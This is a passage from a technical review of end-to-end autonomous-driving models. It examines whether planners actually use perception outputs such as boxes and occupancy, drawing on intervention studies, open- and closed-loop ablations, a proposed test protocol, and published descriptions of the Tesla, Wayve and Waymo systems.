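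When Guo and colleagues hid the flagged agents, SparseDrive's average distance from the human trajectory rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate rose from 0 to 0.08 per cent. They conclude that these open-loop scores are largely insensitive to which agents a plan depends on. They may be right, but both scores got slightly worse, so some of the hidden agents may have been useful.

The audit by Guo and colleagues does not measure the effect of the box itself, which is its most important limit as a test of whether the planner uses the boxes. They set an agent's latent feature to zero after the detector had run and then reran the planning head, but they do not describe changing the agent's anchor box. The planner may therefore still have received the agent's position. A feature of zeros may also be an unfamiliar input that disturbs the plan for reasons unrelated to the agent.

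The audit also supports only limited conclusions about driving because it covers one real planner, clears the planner's memory between frames so that each is treated separately, and never executes a plan. Guo and colleagues leave UniAD and VAD for later work. The physics prior also relies on the detector's outputs, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, CADET has no query to remove and no box for calculating ρ.

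CADET can also wrongly flag a pedestrian who is detected with low confidence. Suppose a pedestrian half hidden by the van is detected with a confidence of 0.4, is fully in the car's corridor and has a class weight of 1.2. Her ρ is 0.48, too low for automatic protection. If she has more influence on the plan than anyone else in the scene, her score is 1 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.52, and CADET flags her as a mistaken dependency. Hiding her would then remove the query that made the car brake.

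### Editing latent features

Jeon and colleagues changed features instead of deleting them. They trained a probe to predict where another vehicle would go, then added the probe's direction for a chosen location to that vehicle's feature. For example, if the model expected the vehicle to stay in its lane, the edit could make the model's internal forecast show it entering the self-driving car's path. In the three models they tested, the self-driving car's plan changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases.

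This is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because a specific change to another vehicle's forecast affected the car's plan. But Jeon and colleagues read the new plan with a second probe and did not let the car drive it. The models also received lists of vehicles and map elements, not camera images. The method follows *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which used probe directions to make an agent in a puzzle game form a worse plan and carry it out. A driving study would provide the same kind of evidence if it let the car drive after the forecast was changed.

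Gagvani and colleagues compared the effects of editing images with the effects of changing a model's internal features. In one scene, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. They found the features that responded most to edits like this one, then increased them one at a time without altering the image. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the image and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. A feature that responds clearly to a red light can therefore have little effect on the decision to stop.

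*Driving the Wrong Way* similarly found that the features most active in a scene were often not those that contributed most to the chosen trajectory's score. Some features that responded to a car ahead also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because queues and red lights often occur together. An engineer who relied on that score's name would therefore misunderstand what it measures.

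Switching off three of the model's 256 extracted features raised its overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The original model, without the added feature extractor, scored 0.524. The edited model stayed on the road more often and had fewer collisions, but made less progress. These features affected the driving, although they have no specified meaning.

### Changing how the plan uses the output

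Switching UniAD's occupancy optimiser on and off offers a cleaner test. *NeuroNCAP* gives the closed-loop collision rates for several types of scenario:

| Other car | Optimiser off (%) | Optimiser on (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 87.8 | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| Approaching head-on | 98.4 | 92.4 | 6.0 |
| Approaching from the side | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |

In at least half of the stationary cases, therefore, whether UniAD crashed depended on the occupancy output. The same was true in very few of the cases where a car approached from the side, and an average over all the scenarios would hide this difference. The optimiser also sometimes pushed waypoints the wrong way and steered the car into the obstacle. The tests did not include pedestrians because the simulator could not render them realistically.

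Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, replaced UniAD's planner with each of sixteen conventional planners. These received UniAD's decoded objects, forecasts, occupancy and road area, along with the car's motion and the navigation command, but none of its latent features. In a photorealistic simulator, nine drove better than UniAD's own planner and seven drove worse. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

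In 31 of the 182 runs where UniAD's planner hit a car, the best conventional planner finished the route. Look attributes these crashes to UniAD's planner, not its perception. The result shows that UniAD's readable outputs can support better driving than its own planner achieves. But once the two planners steer differently, the cameras capture different images, so the same perception network produces different detections in each run. The conventional planner may also have avoided some crashes by driving into easier situations.

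### A test protocol for one model

To test whether a model depends on an output, the engineer must first state the claim precisely, for example that the car brakes for a pedestrian because of the box predicted for her. The engineer then fixes the model's weights and lists every module that reads the box. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) records plans before UniAD's occupancy optimiser and SparseDrive's collision check are applied. That suits a study of the learned planner, but it would miss the influence of any output used in those later steps. The protocol should therefore measure both the plan before such steps and the plan the car follows.

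For each pair of scenes, with and without the pedestrian, the engineer makes these interventions:

1. Write the original box back unchanged. The plan should stay the same, which confirms that the test equipment does not affect it.
2. Remove only the box from the scene with the pedestrian.
3. Add only the box to the scene without her.
4. Move the box by 0.5, 1 and 2 metres, to check that the plan responds in the right direction and by a sensible amount.
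5. Keep the box fixed and swap in features from a scene that differs only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of her coat. Any change in the plan reveals a bypass.
6. Make similar edits to the box of an object that should not matter, such as a parked car far behind.

If the model has a memory, the engineer must repeat the edit in every frame and in the stored queries. Otherwise, a pedestrian whose box was removed from the current frame may reappear through information stored from the previous one.

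The scenes should vary in distance, lighting, how much of the pedestrian is visible and detector confidence. Some should contain another reason to brake, such as a red light, because the plan may depend on the box only when that reason is absent. Chembu and colleagues provide a useful set of scene changes, including removing a road user, freezing it in place, moving it and changing its speed. The engineer should report each type of scene separately because UniAD's dependence on occupancy varied so much in *NeuroNCAP*.

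The engineer then simulates the car driving through each edited scene and records whether it collides, its speed at impact and how close it comes to the pedestrian. A small change in one plan can disappear when the model replans, or build up over several seconds until it determines the outcome.

The pass criterion can use the share of the total effect that passes through the box, measured both ways:

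share when added = [P(z₀, b₁) − P(z₀, b₀)] / total effect

share when removed = [P(z₁, b₁) − P(z₁, b₀)] / total effect

Both shares are 1 for a planner that reads only the box and 0 for one that never reads it. A strict test might require both to be at least 0.9. In the pedestrian scene, the added box would then have to produce at least 3.15 of the usual 3.5 m/s² of braking. At that minimum, the car would stop from 30 km/h in 11.0 metres instead of 9.9. The engineer can choose the threshold according to how much extra stopping distance the safety margin allows. When a scene's total effect is close to zero, dividing by it makes the shares meaningless, so the test needs a fixed limit on the change instead.

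The number of scenes determines how strong a claim the test can support. If 300 independent scenes of one type all pass, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such scenes would fail. Frames from the same drive do not count as independent scenes. Making the same claim for each of six scene types would require 1,800 passes.

The simulated driving must agree with the shares. If the planner depends on the box, the car should brake when a box is added where there is no pedestrian, and drive on towards a pedestrian in plain view when her box is removed. Braking in the second case is safer for the pedestrian, but it means the box is not what makes the car stop.

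## What auxiliary tasks change in closed-loop driving

Most published evidence that perception heads help planning comes from retraining ablations like those on UniAD. For years, researchers ran these ablations mostly in open loop on nuScenes, where a planner can score well without any perception.

### Open-loop scores and the car's own speed

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command, with no camera input. They compared it with UniAD, VAD and a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed.

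| Planner | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Kerb crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD without the car's status | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD, status in the BEV module | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| UniAD, status in the BEV module and planner | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, status in the BEV module and planner | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

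Ego-MLP matches or beats every version of UniAD on distance and collisions, partly because the car is driving straight in 73.9 per cent of nuScenes, so carrying on as before is usually close to what the human driver did. The car's status can also reveal the driver's reaction, as the brake light does in the standard example of causal confusion. If the driver has already begun to brake for the pedestrian at the van, a blind network can keep braking.

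Li and colleagues also gave blank images to a trained VAD model that received the car's status. Its detection and mapping scores fell to zero, but the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Collisions rose from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent and kerb crossings from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent, so their description of the planning as largely unaffected is fair only for distance. The cameras evidently mattered in a small share of scenes, too few to change the average distance much.

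Changing the reported speed had a much larger effect. With the images intact, halving the speed raised the distance error to 3.19 metres, and setting the speed to zero raised the error to 6.16 metres. The planned distance was therefore roughly proportional to the reported speed. A planner ought to use its speed, so this dependence is not a fault in itself, but it is worrying that the plan changed so little without visual information.

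These results make UniAD's published ablations harder to interpret. The three versions of UniAD in the table have the same perception tasks, yet their collision rates differ by up to 0.40 percentage points. In the original ablation, adding all the tasks lowered the rate by 0.34 points, though the comparison is rough because the two papers measured collisions on different grids. If every version in the ablation received the car's status in the same way, the status cannot explain the differences between them. But the ablation then measures only what perception tasks add for a planner that already receives the car's speed, on mostly straight roads.

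When most scenes in a dataset are on straight roads, the average result can be the opposite of the result in turns, where perception matters most. Li and colleagues added a mapping task to BEV-Planner, their simple planner trained without perception labels. Its overall collision rate rose from 0.59 to 0.89 per cent, although kerb crossings fell from 4.26 to 2.60 per cent. When the command was to turn, collisions fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. But turns make up only about 13 per cent of the evaluation scenes, so the increase on straight roads, from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent, outweighed the improvement in turns.

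In the same experiment, BEV-Planner improved on all three measures when it started from weights trained on mapping and had no mapping task afterwards. Its collision rate was then 0.42 per cent. Map labels can therefore help a planner even if it has no map head when it drives.

Developers can also improve an open-loop score in ways that may make the driving worse. UniAD's occupancy optimiser lowered collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent in these tests, but raised kerb crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. In the *NeuroNCAP* simulations, the same optimiser prevented more than half of UniAD's crashes into stationary cars. Developers can establish whether the reduction in collisions justifies the extra kerb crossings only by having the car drive the planned path.

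### What retraining without a task measures

Let θ₁ be the weights of a model trained with box labels and θ₀ the weights of the same design trained without them. If S is a driving score, a retraining ablation measures

training effect = S(θ₁) − S(θ₀)

An intervention on the finished model instead keeps θ₁ and changes only the box. Either effect can occur without the other. PARA-Drive planned better when its training included occupancy labels, although its planner never reads the occupancy grid. A planner might also rely on boxes in every scene and still have a training effect of zero, if a version trained without box labels learned to respond to pedestrians from the driving data alone. A positive training effect is therefore evidence that the labels improved the network, not that the finished planner uses the boxes.

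"Removing a task" can also mean several things. Developers may set the task's loss weight to zero, which leaves the network's structure unchanged. They may delete a whole module, which also removes parameters and inputs to the planner. Or they may keep the perception heads but stop using their outputs to train the planner.

The early closed-loop studies mostly tested perception as an input. In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) trained agents for simulated tasks, including urban driving. Agents given representations such as depth and segmentation learned faster, performed better and coped better with unfamiliar environments. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) gave planners in the CARLA simulator a segmented image of the road. The planners drove well even when the segmentation came from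 far fewer and cheaper labels than usual, and their results varied less between training runs than those of end-to-end models.

TransFuser, whose extended version appeared in 2022, used auxiliary losses for depth, segmentation, mapping and vehicle detection. But models can also take shortcuts in closed-loop tests. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that leading CARLA models, including TransFuser, recovered from drifting sideways largely by steering towards the next navigation point, which can keep a model in its lane even if it hasn't learned much about lanes.

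### Closed-loop ablations since 2025

Many recent studies use Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes, each built around a difficult situation. Its driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. Its success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes without a collision or other infraction. The drives in its training data come from an automated expert with access to the simulator's true state.

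AD-MLP, which plans from the car's status and past path, matched leading models on nuScenes but completes none of the 220 closed-loop routes successfully. UniAD and VAD have perception heads but succeed on only 16.36 and 15.00 per cent of the routes, respectively.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, started from a model much like VAD and used its perception outputs to train the planner. They added three losses:

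- A lane-choice loss teaches the planner to select the lane in which the expert ended up.
- A centreline loss replaces points on the expert's path with nearby points on the predicted centre of that lane.
- A collision loss penalises a plan whose outline overlaps another road user's predicted box.

For the centreline loss, let eₜ be the expert's position at time t and pₜ the nearest point on the predicted centreline. The planner's target is

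targetₜ = pₜ if ‖eₜ − pₜ‖ ≤ w, and eₜ otherwise

where w is a fixed distance. If w is 1 metre and the expert was 0.4 metres left of the centreline, the planner learns to drive on the centreline. If the expert swung out by 2 metres to pass the van, the planner learns the expert's actual position.

Huang and colleagues tested the losses on the merging and overtaking routes. The success rates below are averages of the two categories.

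| Training of the planner | Distance from recorded path (m) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 | 14.89 |
| Imitation and centreline | 0.78 | 25.35 |
| Imitation, centreline and lane choice | 0.75 | 34.10 |
| Imitation and all three losses | 0.77 | 54.17 |
| Imitation and collision loss | 0.90 | 15.84 |
| All three losses, no imitation | 2.89 | 33.40 |

The last row is strong evidence against relying on open-loop distance. The version in that row strayed more than three times as far from the recorded path as the imitation-only version, but succeeded more than twice as often. It still depended on the expert's driving, because the recorded path determines the target lane and the points on the centreline.

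The collision loss raised the success rate by 20 points when the two lane losses were present, but by only 1 point without them. Adding the collision loss alone lowered overtaking success from 13.33 to 6.67 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the car became too cautious around stationary obstacles because it lacked information about which lanes it could move into. The value of one auxiliary task can therefore depend heavily on the others, and a single ablation does not measure a fixed contribution.

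The results show that perception outputs can make good training targets. Every version in this experiment kept its perception heads and labels, so the results do not show how the model would drive without perception training. After training, a geometric rule uses the decoded centrelines to select which lane features the planner receives, so moving a centreline can change the plan. The predicted boxes enter the collision loss only during training, as the forecasts do in VAD.

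Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *UnsDrive*, gave predicted occupancy a larger role at run time. Their planner is for trucks in open-pit mines, where there are no lane markings and spoil heaps block the view. It distinguishes occupied, free and unknown space. If lidar has observed a cell in n of the last N frames, its visibility is V = n/N, and

P_occ = V · p

P_unk = 1 − V

where p is the original predicted probability that an obstacle occupies the cell. The risk at a planned position is r = P_occ + αP_unk, with α between 0 and 1. A training loss penalises plans whose risk exceeds a tolerance. At run time, the planner generates several trajectories and scores each one with a learned quality term and penalties for occupied and unknown space.

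Poor visibility raises the risk this formula assigns to cells that appear empty, but oddly, it lowers the risk assigned to an obstacle whenever p is greater than α. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to a worker standing beside a truck, but the lidar has observed that cell in only one of four frames. With α at 0.5, the risk is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.58. If the lidar had observed the cell in every frame, the risk would be 0.8.

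In MineLoop, a mining simulator that Zeng and colleagues built, giving the planner the occupancy representation raised its closed-loop success rate from 55.12 to 63.89 per cent. Adding the training loss raised it by less than 2 points, to 65.61, and adding the scorer raised it to 68.56. The order of importance seems to differ in open-loop tests, where the training loss cut collisions by almost half, from 0.26 to 0.14 per cent.

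The occupancy step added labels and also gave the planner a new input, with its own latent features and visibility measured over several frames. Training the same occupancy branch without occupancy labels would separate the value of the labels from that of the added network and lidar information. The scorer is different because it uses predicted occupancy to choose between trajectories, so changing the grid can change the truck's path. Its learned quality term can still outweigh the penalties, as the learned cost in ST-P3 can.

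*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to create simulated traffic for training. The model takes recorded scenes, reduces them to boxes and lines, and tries out different speeds. A simple simulation rewards progress and penalises collisions. At first the other road users follow their recorded paths even when the car does something new, so if it brakes suddenly, the car behind may drive straight through it. Later in training, a forecasting head predicts how the others would react to the car's plan.

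In 200 altered scenes, these reactive forecasts led to 70 collisions with the car, compared with at least 147 for the alternatives. Using them in training raised the driving score from 70.28 to 74.00 on ten Bench2Drive routes and lowered collisions from 0.20 to 0.09 per hundred metres. On the road, the forecasting head works from a plan that already exists, so its forecast cannot change that plan. An output can therefore help train a planner but only accompany the plan in the finished car.

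The table lists the ablations most relevant to intermediate outputs. Each success rate is a single published figure, with no measure of variation across repeated training runs.

| Study and test | What the ablation removes | Success without it (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Bench2Drive merging and overtaking | All three perception-based planning losses | 14.89 | 54.17 |
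| Zeng and colleagues, MineLoop | Occupancy representation | 55.12 | 63.89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, MineLoop | Loss for plans that enter occupied or unknown space | 63.89 | 65.61 |
| Zeng and colleagues, MineLoop | Occupancy-based scorer | 65.61 | 68.56 |
| Gao and colleagues, ten Bench2Drive routes | Reactive forecasts in training | 40 | 40 |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of perception labels. Planner training seems to matter at least as much as the perception design. Gao and colleagues used SparseDrive's perception encoder, which they trained first and then froze. Their model succeeds on 57.27 per cent of all Bench2Drive routes, compared with 16.71 per cent for SparseDrive. A different set of perception heads cannot account for the gain, though the planner's structure changed as well as its training.

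### Strong planners without perception heads

The register-based model of Kirby and colleagues has no head for boxes, maps or a BEV grid. They evaluated it mainly on NAVSIM, which is only partly closed-loop. NAVSIM gets one plan from the model for a recorded moment and scores it as if the car had followed it, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Other road users keep to their recorded paths, and the model receives no new images. A dangerous plan therefore loses points even if it is close to the human path, but the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. A second version of the benchmark adds generated images from shifted and rotated positions, which tests recovery a little better.

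On the first version of NAVSIM, the model scored 93.7 out of 100, compared with 83.4 for UniAD, 84.0 for PARA-Drive and 94.8 for the human driver. A blind planner, which receives only the car's status, scored 65.6, so NAVSIM is much harder than nuScenes for this kind of planner.

Kirby and colleagues avoid box labels as direct targets, but their model still learns from perception labels indirectly. Like Hydra-MDP, it learns to predict the scores of a rule-based evaluator, which needs a map and the true positions of other road users. If ten candidate trajectories pass through the place where a pedestrian is standing and the evaluator marks all ten as collisions, the network can learn roughly where she is from those marks.

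Predicting six separate scores also helped the model learn, giving 90.0 on the validation set compared with 88.2 for predicting only the total. General visual pretraining made a much larger difference. The model's image network starts from DINOv2, which learned visual features from unlabelled images, and the score fell to 70.1 when the network started from random weights instead. A planner may therefore need perception heads less if its image network has already learned to represent objects some other way.

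Kirby and colleagues then ran the model in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real scenes, without training it there. The difference from UniAD was much smaller.

| HUGSIM scenarios | Register-based model | UniAD |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 64.9 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 20.6 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 6.6 |
| All | 35.7 | 32.7 |

UniAD did better in the medium and hard scenarios, so the register-based model's overall lead depends on the easy and extreme ones. Some of HUGSIM's scenes come from nuScenes, UniAD's usual training set, which may have helped UniAD. The comparison still suggests that a planner can drive about as well as UniAD without decoding boxes or maps. It doesn't show whether perception heads would improve the register-based model, because the two models differ in almost everything else.

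TCP-traj also shows that good driving does not require perception heads. It has no detection or mapping head, yet it succeeds on 30.00 per cent of Bench2Drive routes, nearly twice UniAD's rate. It does train on privileged information, by imitating the internal features of an expert that has access to the simulator's true state. Huang and colleagues list its average success across five driving skills as 34.22 per cent with this imitation and 28.51 per cent without it.

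*AutoE2E* is weaker evidence. Its only active auxiliary task is to reconstruct the route, and its segmentation head has a loss weight of zero. However, 98 per cent of its parameters belong to a frozen camera network taken from BEVFormer v2, an object detector. The planner therefore uses features learned from detection labels, even though no head decodes objects. The model also receives a map of lanes, crossings and traffic-light positions, so it does not have to infer the road layout from its cameras.

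Its published scores are open-loop. Over three seconds, its average error is 0.744 metres, compared with 1.162 metres for continuing at constant velocity. The route it receives is made by fitting the driver's whole recorded path to the map, so it already contains the driver's choice of lanes. The developers report that the first closed-loop test ended in a failure they could diagnose, and they do not claim validated closed-loop driving.

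The route head also shows that an output can be accurate without the plan following it. It reconstructs the route with an overlap of 0.999 out of 1, but a car two metres wide stays inside the 3.5-metre route corridor in only 40 to 42 per cent of planned steps. The head decodes features that come almost directly from the route input, so its accuracy confirms only that encoding preserved the route information.

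### How far to trust the differences

Choosing different routes or retraining the model with another random seed could change these scores by chance. Huang and colleagues' published percentages are consistent with 80 merging and 45 overtaking routes. If those counts are right, their imitation-only model succeeded on about 19 of the 125 routes and the full model on 61. That difference of 42 routes is far too large to attribute to the choice of routes, and scores would have to vary enormously between training runs to produce it.

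The PerlAD result is much less certain. A gain of 3.72 points averaged over ten routes is the same as a gain of about 37 points on one route, so a single avoided crash could account for most of it. The fall in collisions supports the claim that reactive forecasts help, but it comes from the same ten routes.

Training each version several times would make small differences easier to judge. Suppose the driving score has a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is 3√(2/n). Each version needs six runs for a true gain of 3.72 points to be at least twice the standard error. With one run of each, the standard error is 4.2 points, which is larger than the gain.

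Simulated labels are also a problem because they are cleaner than real ones. CARLA supplies exact lane centrelines, even through junctions where no line is painted, and MineLoop calculates occupied and hidden space from its own geometry. The models then drive in the same simulator that supplied their training images. Human labellers make mistakes and cannot mark what they cannot see, so a planner that benefits from perfect centrelines may gain less from hand-labelled ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate perception, and Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested theirs on a physical truck.

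A cleaner experiment would train a model with and without one perception loss, several times each, keeping the architecture, starting weights, inputs and driving data fixed. Both versions would drive the same closed-loop routes. Engineers could then edit the predicted boxes in the version trained with the loss to find out whether its planner uses them.

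## Two-stage and single-network systems in industry

Companies that put end-to-end models on the road publish mostly talks, interviews and blog posts, which describe the architecture only in outline. The broadest distinction is between two-stage and single-network systems. In a two-stage system, a perception network turns sensor data into a description of the scene, and a second learned network plans from that description. In a single-network system, one model maps sensor data to a trajectory, or directly to steering and acceleration.

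### What passes between the stages

The term "two-stage" leaves open what the perception network hands over. It may be a readable list b of boxes and lanes, or a set of latent features z:

plan = P(b) or plan = P(z)

With a readable list, developers can write a contract, a specification that both stages must meet, as in a modular stack. The contract might require the perception network to locate every pedestrian up to 40 metres away to within half a metre. Engineers can then give the planner made-up lists in which pedestrians are up to half a metre out of place, and check that the car still leaves them enough room.

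When the perception network passes latent features to the planner, the number of features is fixed but their meanings are undefined. The network may pass 256 numbers for the pedestrian at the van, and nobody can specify which values would be correct. An engineer therefore cannot test the planner on an invented pedestrian by typing in the numbers, but has to generate images of her and run the perception network on them. Every test of the planner is then also a test of perception. If retraining the perception network changes what the numbers encode, the planner needs new tests too.

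| Design | Testing perception alone | Testing the planner alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, readable list | Compare the list with labels | Supply invented lists |
| Two-stage, latent features | Only what a head can decode | Only with features computed from sensor data |
| Two-stage, both | The list, but not the features | Only with features computed from sensor data |
| Single network | Only what a head can decode | No separate planner to test |

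Understanding AI quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, and that a system can keep its modules and still learn as a whole. One example is a 2023 planner from NVIDIA and Nanyang Technological University, which predicts how other vehicles would respond to each candidate trajectory and then scores the results. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (Lan and Hao, 2024) reports that the planner's developers found that training the predictor and the scorer together worked significantly better than training them separately. Both versions had the same two modules, so the comparison supports joint training but doesn't show that removing the modules would help.

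A single network can still have a defined interface for its inputs and outputs. The Autoware Foundation specifies that *AutoE2E* receives camera images, a map and a route, and outputs 6.4 seconds of acceleration and curvature in steps of 0.1 seconds. An engineer can check that the model accepts those inputs and returns an output in that form, but judging whether the output is safe requires evaluating the driving.

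### Tesla

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, said that the company's system uses a single network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next action. He said it no longer explicitly detects vehicles or road boundaries, though developers can train it to do so "as auxiliary things". The same model can output 3D occupancy, objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, and can answer questions in plain language about why it made a decision. But he said that only the control actions matter in the car and that "Everything else is auxiliary".

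In February, Elluswamy (2026) explained in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that developers can attach these outputs during training and that "at test time you can detach it". An output that developers can detach without affecting the driving is an accompanying output, like the perception heads in PARA-Drive. Training on it may still have improved the network, and Elluswamy says the extra outputs help the model learn the right actions.

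The timing supports this reading for at least one output. Elluswamy said that Tesla's network takes hundreds of milliseconds to reconstruct the surrounding scene in 3D, and that the car issues 36 control commands a second. The car would issue about 11 commands during a 300-millisecond reconstruction, so it is unlikely to wait for a reconstruction before each command.

In a second talk in June, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) gave the outputs a larger role. He said that they resemble "reasoning traces that help produce the correct action", and that when an action is wrong, engineers can trace which part of the reasoning failed. He could be referring to training, or to an option he mentioned in 2025, in which the model takes longer over a difficult scene and generates reasoning before it acts. In that case, the action could depend on the reasoning, as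 in the text-first models described earlier. Elluswamy doesn't say how often Tesla's cars drive this way.

In the June talk, Elluswamy also claims that the traces allow Tesla to "make guarantees" about rare situations. In his example, cones block the road, and an engineer checks whether the model recognised the closure. But a correct trace does not show that the model's action depended on it. Elluswamy warns that a model could wrongly learn to brake because tree branches are shaking. An accurate reconstruction of the scene would not reveal that fault.

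Tesla also replays old failures with new versions of the network, using a second network to generate the camera images. In one case, an earlier version had driven too close to a pedestrian. In the replay, the new version begins to move over as soon as the pedestrian emerges from behind a parked car. These replays are useful closed-loop evidence, though their value depends on how realistic the generated video is. They are also black-box tests, since they evaluate only the driving.

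### Wayve

Wayve, a London company that licenses its software to carmakers, also describes its system as one network. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interviewer described it as sensor inputs, motion output and a gigantic neural network in the middle. Chief executive Alex Kendall agreed that this was right "at a very simple level". He said that good tools now exist for understanding how such networks reason, but called it "naive" to expect to find a single thing that caused an outcome. An intervention test can establish that a box affects the plan without showing that it is the only cause.

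Some of Wayve's own descriptions suggest more structure. In a July 2026 Reuters report, Shirouzu writes that the system produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's architecture diagram, but found no details of how it works. A 2024 Wayve post mentioned an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem with latent representations, which could take in data from additional sensors.

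If the safety map is a readable grid and the planner rejects any path through an unsafe cell, the map constrains the plan and engineers can test it separately. Neither is assured if the map is a latent feature that the planner can weigh freely. Kendall told Sequoia that Wayve needs an architecture that is functionally safe and supports a "robust behavioral safety case". He was sceptical of combining a learned system with a rule-based one, which he thinks often brings the worst of both.

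Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in its Elgrand van in the year ending March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters the system was the "most advanced" but it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". His remark carries more weight than a rival's criticism would, because Nissan is a customer and is examining the technology closely.

Wayve's system is already in use in London, with drivers still on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). Passenger cars with the system are due from 2027, starting with hands-off driver assistance, according to a Wayve release on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan website. Mercedes-Benz has also signed an agreement with Wayve to put the system in production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*).

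Outsiders can confirm some of the hardware. Driving Vision News (2026) inspected a test car and found cameras on all sides and no lidar, with radar being added. But outsiders can't tell from a test ride what one part of a network passes to another.

### Waymo

In December 2025, Waymo described a system with three components that it trains together. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects, semantic information and learned embeddings. A vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to generate trajectories, forecasts and maps.

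The decoder probably receives both readable objects and latent features. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a slide deck by the company's head of machine-learning platform, labels the sensor encoder's output "Objects, sensor embeddings". Understanding AI suspects that the "objects" are learned vectors, as in an earlier Waymo research paper. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the same outlet that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving, which is consistent with this. But Waymo also refers to "compact, materialized structured representations", so at least some of the objects seem to exist in explicit form.

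Understanding AI writes that Waymo can test each component separately, for example by checking that the sensor encoder finds every object in a scene. That test checks the objects but not the embeddings, so in this respect Waymo's system is more like the several-paths diagram than a modular stack.

Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, according to its 2026 list of lessons. If that layer uses detected objects, they can constrain the car's motion even when the decoder ignores them. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also says the decoder generates signals for validating trajectories, so the layer and the planner may share some errors.

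Waymo's full model is too large to run in a car, so the company trains smaller "student" models with a similar structure to reproduce its behaviour. An intervention test on the large model would therefore not test the weights in the car.

### NVIDIA, Momenta, Horizon Robotics and Motional

Because NVIDIA released the weights of its Alpamayo models, outside researchers (Nguyen et al.; Manalu et al.) were able to edit the models' rationales and measure how the trajectories changed. But a carmaker that trains a smaller model from Alpamayo would have to repeat those tests on its own version.

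The descriptions of other companies' systems in Lan and Hao's review date from 2022 and 2023 and are useful mainly as history. Lan and Hao worked from talks, videos and news, and label some of their conclusions as speculation. They report that Momenta, a Chinese supplier, built a map from sensor data as the car drove and used it for planning. Momenta aimed to have fully end-to-end driving by 2025. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese chip and software company, presented a planner that computed a heatmap over space and time and used a solver to make the final plan safe and comfortable. Motional, an American robotaxi company, generated many trajectories, removed some with an "interpretable safety filter", and scored the rest with a learned model.

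Lan and Hao also inferred that Tesla planned from an occupancy network. Elluswamy said in 2025 that a single network without explicit perception had been driving Tesla's cars for "the last few years". Either Tesla changed its design soon after the talk that Lan and Hao watched, or their inference was wrong.

| System | Outputs mentioned | Does the planner read them? | Outside evidence on that question |
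|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2025–26 | Occupancy, objects, road boundaries, 3D scene, text | Not needed for driving; text may sometimes come first | None cited in the talks |
| Wayve, 2025–26 | Safety map, safe paths | Unclear | Nissan finds decisions hard to trace |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | Objects, semantics, map elements | Probably, along with latent features | Press analysis, partly inference |
| NVIDIA Alpamayo | Written rationale, manoeuvre label | The decoder attends to the rationale's features | Interventions on released weights |
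| Momenta, 2023 | Map built while driving | Apparently | Inference from a talk |
| Horizon Robotics, 2023 | Heatmap, possibly occupancy | Apparently, in the final solver | Partly inference |

### The reasons companies give

Companies that have moved to a single network say that interfaces between modules lose information. Elluswamy calls the interface between perception and planning "very lossy" and says that uncertainty is hard to pass through it. His example is a group of chickens beside the road, whose leg movements reveal whether they are about to cross. To use those movements, a modular system would need a detector for them and a field in the interface to pass its output to the planner.

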